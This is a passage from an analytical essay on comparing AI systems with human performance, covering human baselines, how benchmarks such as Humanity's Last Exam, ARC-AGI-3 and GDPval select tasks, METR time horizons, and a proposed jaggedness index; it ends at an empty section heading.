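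Suppose a system is exactly at the human median on each of ten abilities. If the abilities are independent, a person has a 1/2 chance of being above the median on any one of them and a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or 1 in 1,024, of being above it on all ten.

People's abilities aren't independent, as the correlations between test scores show. Suppose instead that scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. We can then write a person's score on ability *i*, apart from its scale, as

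*c* + *s*ᵢ,

where *c* is the same for all ten abilities, *s*ᵢ is specific to one, and all eleven quantities are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The person is above the median on everything if *c* + *s*ᵢ is above zero for every ability, which means that −*c* is smaller than all ten of the *s*ᵢ. Since −*c* has the same distribution as they do, each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that it is −*c* is 1/11.

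By symmetry, the share of people below the median on all ten abilities equals the share above it on all ten. Those below are the only people the system beats on every ability. If the abilities are independent, 1,022 people in 1,024 are better than the system at something and worse at something else. If the correlations are 0.5, that share falls to nine in 11.

Burnell and colleagues interpret a system that scores above the median on all ten of their faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is correct for each faculty separately, but the half is made up of different people each time. It would also be correct for the average of the ten scores, if the scores are distributed symmetrically. It is wrong if matching a person means being at least as good as them on all ten faculties. To match half the sample in that sense, a system would have to score far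 above the median.

| System's percentile on every ability | People it dominates, if abilities are independent | People it dominates, if every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.1% | 9% |
| 86th | 22% | 50% |
| 93rd | 48% | 68% |
| 99th | 90% | 93% |

Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities as able to match almost anyone in the sample, which is much more accurate. At most 1% of people beat such a system on each ability, so at most 10% beat it on one or more, however the abilities are correlated.

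The calculation is also a reason not to call AI subhuman too quickly. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median on even one faculty as a sign of a significant cognitive weakness. If the correlations between abilities are 0.5, ten people in 11 are below the median on at least one of ten abilities, so most people have significant cognitive weaknesses by this test too. A score far below the median is better evidence of a significant weakness, and a system's distance from the median is more informative than which side of it the system is on.

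A composite human is also different from humanity working together. The composite has the best individual's score on each task, but a group can divide up a single task, such as designing an airliner, check its members' work and continue for decades. Humanity working together is a suitable standard for asking whether AI could take over scientific research or run an economy. It includes everyone, but it is nearly impossible to test, and a fair test would also let many copies of the AI system work together. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes AI that meets this standard, "economy-level AI", from human-level AI and doesn't measure it.

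### Tools, time and money

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves out the conditions of the test, including what people had access to and how hard they tried.

Which tools people and AI systems should have depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. Burnell and colleagues note that a test of memory for historical events no longer measures memory if the system searches the internet. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, Morris and colleagues would compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is what the car would replace. They leave open whether people should generally have tools, including AI tools, in such comparisons.

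*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has a human baseline from 424 online workers with experience of testing AI. They were paid £15 an hour, spent about three minutes on each question, and could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The baseline may realistically reflect how people answer questions in 2026, but it doesn't measure what they know, and comparing it with a 2020 baseline would make people seem much more knowledgeable than before.

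Practice matters because a model may have seen thousands of similar problems in training, while a person may be seeing the format for the first time. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. The experts in *SciPredict* answered the questions twice, the second time with background knowledge, to mirror how the models were tested.

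Giving one side more attempts can reverse a result when only the best attempt counts. A system that succeeds on 40% of its attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five, which is higher than the 60% chance of a person who is more reliable on each attempt but gets only one.

Giving humans and AI the same number of attempts can mean spending far more on the humans. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, including salary, or about 32 times as much. Comparing equal numbers of attempts seems fair for finding out who designs better experiments, but a laboratory deciding how to spend its budget should compare what it gets for the same money. Both sides also had 120 hours for each attempt, but if the clock runs overnight, only the model can use all of that time.

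Changing the instructions can affect a model's performance about as much as switching from one model version to the next. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the practice data on four of the problems, because real research problems often come without either. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the same expert baseline fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with only four problems. The experts had only done the version with clear scoring. Without it, their efficiency might have fallen as much as the model's or hardly at all, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model is worse than people at vaguely defined problems.

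Effort is harder to control. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that compared ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the doctors'. The doctors were replying to strangers online, and might well write longer and more careful answers for their own patients. Collins argues that in such comparisons, the human's mediocrity is often more notable than the AI's competence. The result is still relevant to someone whose only alternative to ChatGPT is asking on Reddit.

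### When equal conditions are unfair

Treating AI and humans identically can still favour one side. For example, a study of how rats and people learn from rewards would favour people if it paid both in dollars, because money doesn't reward rats.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they actually do on a given occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has made a slip. In the paper's example from psychology, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to know that objects should fall, even though their clumsiness hides it.

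Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and he describes three ways to provide it. One is to give machines human limitations. Tiny changes to a photo of a cat can make an image-recognition program call it a dog, although people see no difference. This may be because human eyes don't pick up the changes, rather than because people and programs process images very differently. When researchers made programs view the images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool the programs were large enough to make the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a brief glance.

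Researchers can also test people under the same limitations as machines. For example, some programs confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "black and white bars". When people also had to choose from such labels, their choices matched the programs' more often than chance would predict.

The remaining option is to give people and AI different versions of the task. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photo, but they abruptly fail once the piece shrinks below a critical size. Programs shown the same pieces got worse gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects in a fundamentally different way. But the researchers had selected those pieces for people. When the pieces were selected for the programs, the programs failed abruptly too, so using the same pictures for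 both had exaggerated the difference between them.

Burnell and colleagues point out that language models take in text directly, while people have to see or touch it. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person would on seeing it, which compares how well each understands the text, regardless of how they take it in. Giving people and models the same tools can also make a comparison unequal. A programming environment is very useful to a model that writes code and nearly useless to an adult who has never programmed, so a sample of ordinary adults given the same tools may in practice have none they can use.

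Supporters of either side could explain away any failure as a mere obstacle to performance. Firestone answers that accommodations sometimes confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps only because of the shape of their throats, so researchers raised one with humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees really lack the ability. Likewise, nine image-recognition programs performed at or near chance when classifying two shapes as the same or different. Human limitations couldn't explain this, because people did better, and people and programs had the same two possible answers. Firestone concludes that the difference was probably real. The method is still useful, but the result shouldn't be applied to the AI systems of 2026, because the programs tested were much simpler.

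Whether to remove an obstacle depends on what the comparison is for. A psychologist who wants to know if a program recognises objects as people do should remove as many obstacles as possible. An employer should keep the obstacles that the system will face at work. A system that understands invoices perfectly but can't operate the company's software isn't ready to process invoices, so the employer should test both the system and people with that software.

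### The quality of human baselines

Many published baselines don't meet these standards. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread problems, including samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

The average score of a small group of experts is an imprecise estimate of how well similar experts would do, and the average alone doesn't show this. If ten experts average 70% on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of similar experts runs from about 59% to 81%. A model that scores 78% has beaten the average of those ten, but it may not be better than the average expert.

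Some comparisons use no human sample at all. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with people on several benchmarks, but for office tasks and household robots it sets the human score at 100%, on the grounds that people routinely do such tasks. People make mistakes even on routine tasks, so a measured baseline might be 95% or 70%, which would shrink the apparent gap between AI and humans.

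*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of bias "anthropofabulation", where the standard is an inflated idea of human competence. It argues that critics examine the machines' results closely but rarely question how the supposed human equivalent was chosen and scored. Collins complains of the reverse, that AI often beats people who set a low bar. Both are right about some comparisons, so readers can't correct for bad baselines by assuming they always favor the same side.

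Better reporting would help readers tell which kind of baseline a study uses. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposed methods for testing people in comparisons with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, is more specific about disclosure. Developers should report how many people were tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports by three leading AI developers from spring 2025 with the full standard, which also covers other parts of the tests. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently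 and a few were missing from every report.

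## How benchmarks choose their tasks

An evaluator who tests suitable people under fair conditions can still decide the result in advance by choosing which tasks to keep. Suppose a person and an AI system each solve 60 out of 100 questions. Both solve 36 of them, each solves 24 that the other can't, and neither solves the other 16. Dropping questions that only one of them solves would put the other ahead.

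| Questions kept | Number | Person's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 40 | 60% | 0% |
| Those the person got right | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| Those the AI got right | 60 | 60% | 100% |

Two benchmarks selected their tasks in ways that favour people over AI. Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, kept questions that AI models got wrong, and ARC kept puzzles that people got right.

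### Questions that models got wrong

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* as a harder test because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries wrote questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before accepting a question, the organisers tried it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. After expert review, the organisers published 2,500.

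The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0% for o1. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so someone who guessed at random on those and left the rest blank would average at most 4.8%. GPT-4o did worse than that because the organisers had removed most of the questions it could answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design.

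The filter only partly explains the low scores. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which the organisers had not used to screen questions, scored just 3.0% and 6.6%, so the questions were hard for that whole generation of models.

Phan and colleagues describe the results as a significant gap between AI and the expert human frontier, but they report no test scores for people. That frontier is the combined knowledge of everyone who wrote the questions. The exam covers more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to classical ballet, and no one person knows them all. If there were 100 subjects of equal size, a specialist who answered every question correctly in two of them and guessed at the multiple-choice questions in the rest would score about 7%, slightly less than o1.

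Even the composite human wouldn't get full marks. The organisers didn't expect reviewers to fully check any solution that would take more than five minutes to verify. In a later audit, experts disagreed with the official answers to an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, and to about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Some of the experts may have been wrong, but 85% could be close to the highest achievable score.

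Scores have since risen greatly. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5%, with another model supplying some of the answers. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Phan and colleagues had warned that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but not the ability to do independent research.

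Evaluators then filter the tasks again. For the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. It also removed "saturated" questions, which models had largely mastered, from a test of factual knowledge. The leading model in June scored 64.9 on an earlier version of the index, while the leading model in October scored 58 on the fifth. The score was lower because the tasks had changed, not because models had got worse. Changing the tasks helps tell the best models apart, but tasks then tend to drop out of the comparison once AI can do them, so the headline score is a poor guide to how much AI can do in total.

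### Puzzles that people could solve

In Chollet's original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI scores stayed below 20% until 2024 and then rose quickly.

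For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the designers tested puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people solved. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that AI later overtook the human baseline.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of the progress on its ARC puzzles came from practice on similar ones. A developer could have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. As evidence of such practice, the foundation reports that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Keeping test puzzles secret doesn't help much if they closely resemble the public ones.

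ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and goals. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". To test for novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Beyond the introductory levels, random play was supposed to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries.

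About ten people then played each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. The designers kept a game only if at least two players finished every level the first time they played it. They tested 414 candidates, and the finished benchmark has 135 games.

This is the basis of the claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. The claim is true of the testers as a group, but a typical player does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the whole game in 42% of attempts (145 of 342) on the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another, and the private games are harder. A filter of two successes in ten also lets through some games that most people can't solve, since a game that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of passing.

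The score for each level is

(*h* ÷ *a*)²,

where *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed the level and *a* is the number the AI took. The score has a cap slightly above 1, and an unfinished level scores 0. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so a player who completes the first three at the median human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%.

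At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The forum commentary *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked tasks and a metric that would produce it. The criticism is fair for the human figure, which the selection rule guaranteed. Squaring the ratio also made low AI scores lower. But the designers did not choose games because leading models failed them, so the models' near-total failure was a real finding, at least under the conditions of the test.

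Those conditions could change scores greatly. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. In another, it scored 0% both ways. The designers conclude that models could perceive the games well enough but lacked a general strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception affects the results more than planning does. If that is right, part of the early gap between models and people came from giving models a table of numbers while people saw a picture.

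### GPT-6 Astra

An AI system had almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3 by late October 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write down | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, plus a condensed version of long histories | 99.9% |

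The difference was partly expected, because in July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported how the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed histories, affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare all models through the same minimal interface, and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. That is a reasonable way to compare models with one another, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what she was just thinking without having to write it down.

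With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The median includes only people who completed the level, which makes it harder to beat, but it is still an easier standard than the original one, the second-best player.

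Counting actions also helps AI. A model can calculate for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, while the designers stopped people after 30 minutes. The score also excludes cost. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game. People received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

ARC Prize treats the result as a milestone but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of ordinary life. Astra's score is strong evidence that AI can quickly learn small, unfamiliar systems of rules, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to manage a team or look after a child, where there is no clear signal that the task is complete.

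### Sampling from paid work

Another approach is to start from the work people are paid to do and choose tasks before seeing who can do them. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI chose occupations, such as accounting, nursing and law, that account for a large share of wages and involve mostly non-physical work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. Other professionals grade the AI's work by comparing it with a human expert's, without being told which is which.

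In the first GDPval results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It gave no GDPval figure for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a month after GDPval, gave a very different impression. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and game development. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent in the original study met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

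These two results from autumn 2025, 47.6% and 2.5%, can both be right. Much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce easily, whereas many of the freelance projects need specialised design software and judgement about how something looks or sounds. The freelance projects also took longer, about 29 hours on average (although half took less than 12), compared with about seven hours for an expert on a GDPval task.

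Length matters because a client usually needs the whole project to work. If a project has ten parts and an AI does each part acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole project acceptably only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). With two parts, it would do so 49% of the time.

Grading also widens the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In a comparison with an expert, an AI can win with a flawed report if the expert's report is worse, but a client who needs a working product may reject both. GDPval is therefore better evidence of how AI compares with professionals on well-specified office tasks, while the Remote Labor Index is better evidence of whether a client could hand over an entire job. Neither benchmark is a random sample of paid work. GDPval leaves out mainly physical occupations, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that depends on continuing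 contact with a client or colleagues.

### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

The US government's O*NET database lists the tasks and activities involved in about 1,000 occupations. Its compilers didn't have AI benchmarks in mind, so it is a useful independent check on those benchmarks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to O*NET's categories. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

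The benchmarks concentrated heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They included very few tasks from several other fields, even though most of the work in those fields is done on computers.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

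The benchmarks also tested a narrow set of skills, mostly getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They rarely tested dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues think that developers favour programming because it is easy to specify and a computer can check the answer. That seems likely, though their data can't show developers' motives. Counting tasks is an imperfect measure of emphasis, because developers may pay more attention to a benchmark with 50 tasks than to one with 5,000. But summary scores also weight coding heavily. Coding makes up 25% of Artificial Analysis's index, more than three times the share of employment in all computing and mathematical jobs.

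Adding more tasks of the same kind does little to broaden a benchmark. GDPval had the broadest coverage in this analysis, with 220 public tasks that covered 47.8% of the categories of work and 58.5% of the skills. SWE-bench Pro, a software test, has 731 tasks but covered 17.4% of the categories and 29.3% of the skills.

Coverage figures can overstate a benchmark's breadth, since a single task is enough to count a category as covered. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a more cautious measure, the number of an occupation's relevant activities that its questions represent. For actuarial analysts, three AI models averaged 0.93 on 13 questions, which covered only one of six relevant activities. If the models scored zero on the other five and all six counted equally, the average would be 0.16. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two, but the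 test can't narrow the range.

Sampling by skill lets a benchmark cover many occupations with fewer tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) relies on many occupations sharing skills, so that one data-analysis task can represent similar work in dozens of jobs. The assumption that an AI that can analyse sales figures can also analyse hospital admissions needs testing.

### Tasks arranged by length

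METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, arranges tasks by how long they take people. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A system with a one-hour horizon may take five minutes or all day to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

To estimate it, METR has skilled people do the tasks and records their times, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve. In simplified form, the curve is

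P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. An employer who needs 80% reliability should therefore think of this system as having a horizon of 15 minutes.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models was about an hour and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because human difficulty is hard to use as a scale when the collection has too few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

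These figures come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In July 2025, METR looked at other areas and found similar horizons for some scientific and mathematical questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, as a person would. That estimate is probably out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later test of this skill.

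Even so, a single time horizon for "AI" is ambiguous if horizons vary between fields. For example, a system could have a horizon of eight hours in software and ten minutes in computer use, with *β* equal to 1 in both.

| Share of software tasks | Share of computer-use tasks | Combined time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | About 6 hours 30 minutes |
| 50% | 50% | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 10% | 90% | About 12 minutes |

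The system is the same in all three rows. Human working time is also only a rough measure of difficulty. Copying out a long list takes hours but little skill. An expert may take ten seconds to recognise a faulty argument that a beginner might never spot.

### Language and culture

MMLU became a standard test of general knowledge, and developers translated it to test models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (2024), by Singh and colleagues, audited MMLU's questions and found that 28% depended on knowledge of a particular culture. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. A model may therefore do well on the Swahili translation while knowing very little about Kenya.

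Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of both general questions and questions about the United States, but only 60% of questions about Kenya. It would score 90% on a translated American exam, which tests the language but not knowledge of Kenya. On an exam written in Kenya that also drew 28% of its questions from local knowledge, it would score about 82%.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, found that scores on benchmarks written locally for a particular language correlated more strongly with local users' judgments (0.68) than scores on translated benchmarks did (0.47). Most of the material in the benchmarks it studied came from a few well-resourced countries, including China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

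Newer benchmarks have their own skews. Humanity's Last Exam has contributors from 50 countries and allowed questions about local customs, but it required clear English and recruited auditors from American universities. GDPval and the analysis by Wang and colleagues both use the US economy as the standard. Weighting jobs by employment in Ethiopia or Bangladesh would give far more weight to farming. The nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis's current index do not include Global-MMLU-Lite, a shorter version of the multilingual test.

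The ARC designers tried to avoid the problem by removing all language and cultural symbols. This makes the games fairer to people who can't read English, but not culture-free. The people who tested them were adults in San Francisco, most of whom had presumably played video games and attended school for years. A game in which coloured squares follow arbitrary rules could be as strange to unschooled Kpelle adults as the card-sorting test was, so "easy for humans" might mean easy for people used to puzzles.

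### What should decide which tasks count

Choosing tasks by economic value helps evaluators estimate how much paid work AI could do, which many people care about. Government statistics also give evaluators a list of occupations and wages that they can't easily adjust to suit a favourite model. But pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. Suppose ten carers earn $30,000 each and three lawyers earn $150,000 each. Care gets 77% of the total weight if occupations are weighted by number of workers, but only 40% if they are weighted by total pay. A parent who does the same caring at home gets no weight. AI itself can also shift the weights, since work that machines do cheaply may lose its market value while remaining just as necessary.

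Weighting tasks by how often people do them gives a better measure of ordinary human competence. People spend most of the day on tasks that nobody would put in an exam, such as finding the right door, following a conversation or noticing that the milk has gone off. A benchmark weighted this way would come closest to the everyday meaning of "can do what people can do". It would be hard to build because so many of these tasks are physical, and it would be poor at ranking the best models because they would get most of the text-based tasks right.

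*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that are simple, relatable and easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of related prompts. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts for their "shock value" when a leading model fails, so these scores shouldn't be taken as success rates on everyday tasks in general.

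Novel tasks can separate learning from preparation, which familiar tasks can't do for a system trained on most of the internet. But tasks don't stay novel, and scores rose sharply on ARC-AGI-1 after about five years and on ARC-AGI-3 after about seven months. Novel tasks can also be unlike anything people need to do. A nurse deals with new patients every day but also relies on a great deal of familiar knowledge, and the ARC designers deliberately removed the need for such knowledge from their tasks.

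Selecting for difficulty makes most sense for finding out whether AI can add to what experts already know. It also saves evaluators from paying for thousands of questions that every model gets right. It is the worst of the four methods for measuring breadth, since a test of only hard tasks can't detect failures on easy ones. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, asks how many paired tendons attach to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. On an easy task in Kelly and colleagues' test, several models shown a picture of coffee mugs failed to count the ones with no steam rising from them.

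## Measuring uneven capability and combining scores

An AI system can do well on a test of hard questions and badly on a test of easy ones. Evaluators can measure how uneven its scores are or combine them into one number. Both methods require choices that can change the result as much as the choice of tasks does.

### Jaggedness as a number

The word "jagged" caught on after a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and brief training in using it. On 18 realistic consulting tasks, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the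 right answer. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, cites the experiment as the most direct evidence that AI can help with some tasks and do harm on others that look similar.

The experiment tested consultants who used GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone, so part of the 19-point loss may come from people trusting it too much. The experiment also can't show how uneven GPT-4 was overall, because the researchers deliberately picked a task that GPT-4 would fail.

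Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose an index of jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the AI's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people vary:

*z* = (AI's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation.

They then clip extreme values, for example by counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3, so that one very large lead can't dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the resulting values across tasks. They illustrate it with two Gemini models and two tests, the 15-question mathematics competition AIME and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

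| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = +1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = +2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = +0.47) |
| Average *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tests, the index is half the distance between the two values of *z*. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2 = 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro was smoother because it improved far more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

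The index measures unevenness, not quality, so it is of little use without the program's average score. A program two standard deviations below the human average at everything would have an index of 0, and so would a program two standard deviations above it at everything.

### What the index depends on

Morris and colleagues are right to present the Gemini figures only as an illustration, because the figures are fragile in several ways.

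The index depends heavily on the mix of tests, and a list with many similar tests makes a system's abilities look more even than they are. If an evaluator added eight more mathematics tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's on the original pair, though its abilities would be exactly as uneven as before.

The index also depends on how much people vary. If the human standard deviation on the visual puzzles were 11.4 points instead of 22.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 41% would be 2.04 standard deviations below average and its index would be 2.01. This matters most for tasks that nearly everyone can do. If people average 99% on an everyday task with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that scores 95% is four standard deviations below average, which is clipped to −3. On a harder test where people average 50% with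 a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 4-point deficit is only −0.2. The index may therefore mostly reflect small failures on easy tasks. There is a case for giving these failures more weight, since people find it strange when AI fails at something almost everyone can do.

The two human samples in the example aren't comparable either. Students have to qualify for AIME through an earlier competition, and Morris and colleagues describe them as experts, while the people who tried the puzzles were more ordinary. Most adults would get almost nothing right on AIME. If they were the comparison group, both models would be far more than three standard deviations ahead in mathematics, and the clipped indices would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro would still be smoother, but both models would look considerably more jagged than in the example.

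The tests' maximum scores also distort the index. Full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles, so a system that made no mistakes on either test would have an index of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was less than one question short of full marks on the AIME. On a harder mathematics test, it might have scored further above the human average, and the gap between its two abilities might not have shrunk as much.

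Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", and measuring people against AI models shows why. If the two Gemini models were the reference group, the AI average would be 13.7 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and 58% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The average human score would be about 14 standard deviations below the AI average in mathematics, which is clipped to −3, and 0.36 standard deviations above it on the puzzles. People would then have a jaggedness index of 1.68, higher than either model has in the original example. Two models are far too small a reference group, but a larger one would have the same problem, because whichever group sets the standard has an index of 0 by definition.

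A real person does not have an index of 0, because people are uneven too. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore use the average of a group, in which individual strengths and weaknesses cancel out. If the same people took both tests and their scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of them would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro and about 0.3% at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the scores were uncorrelated, the shares would be about 20% and 3%. On these two tests, then, Gemini 3 Pro was more uneven than most people but within the ordinary human range. Comparing AI with individuals across many tasks would be more informative than comparing it with the average, but the same people would need to take all of the tests.

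### A score for ten abilities

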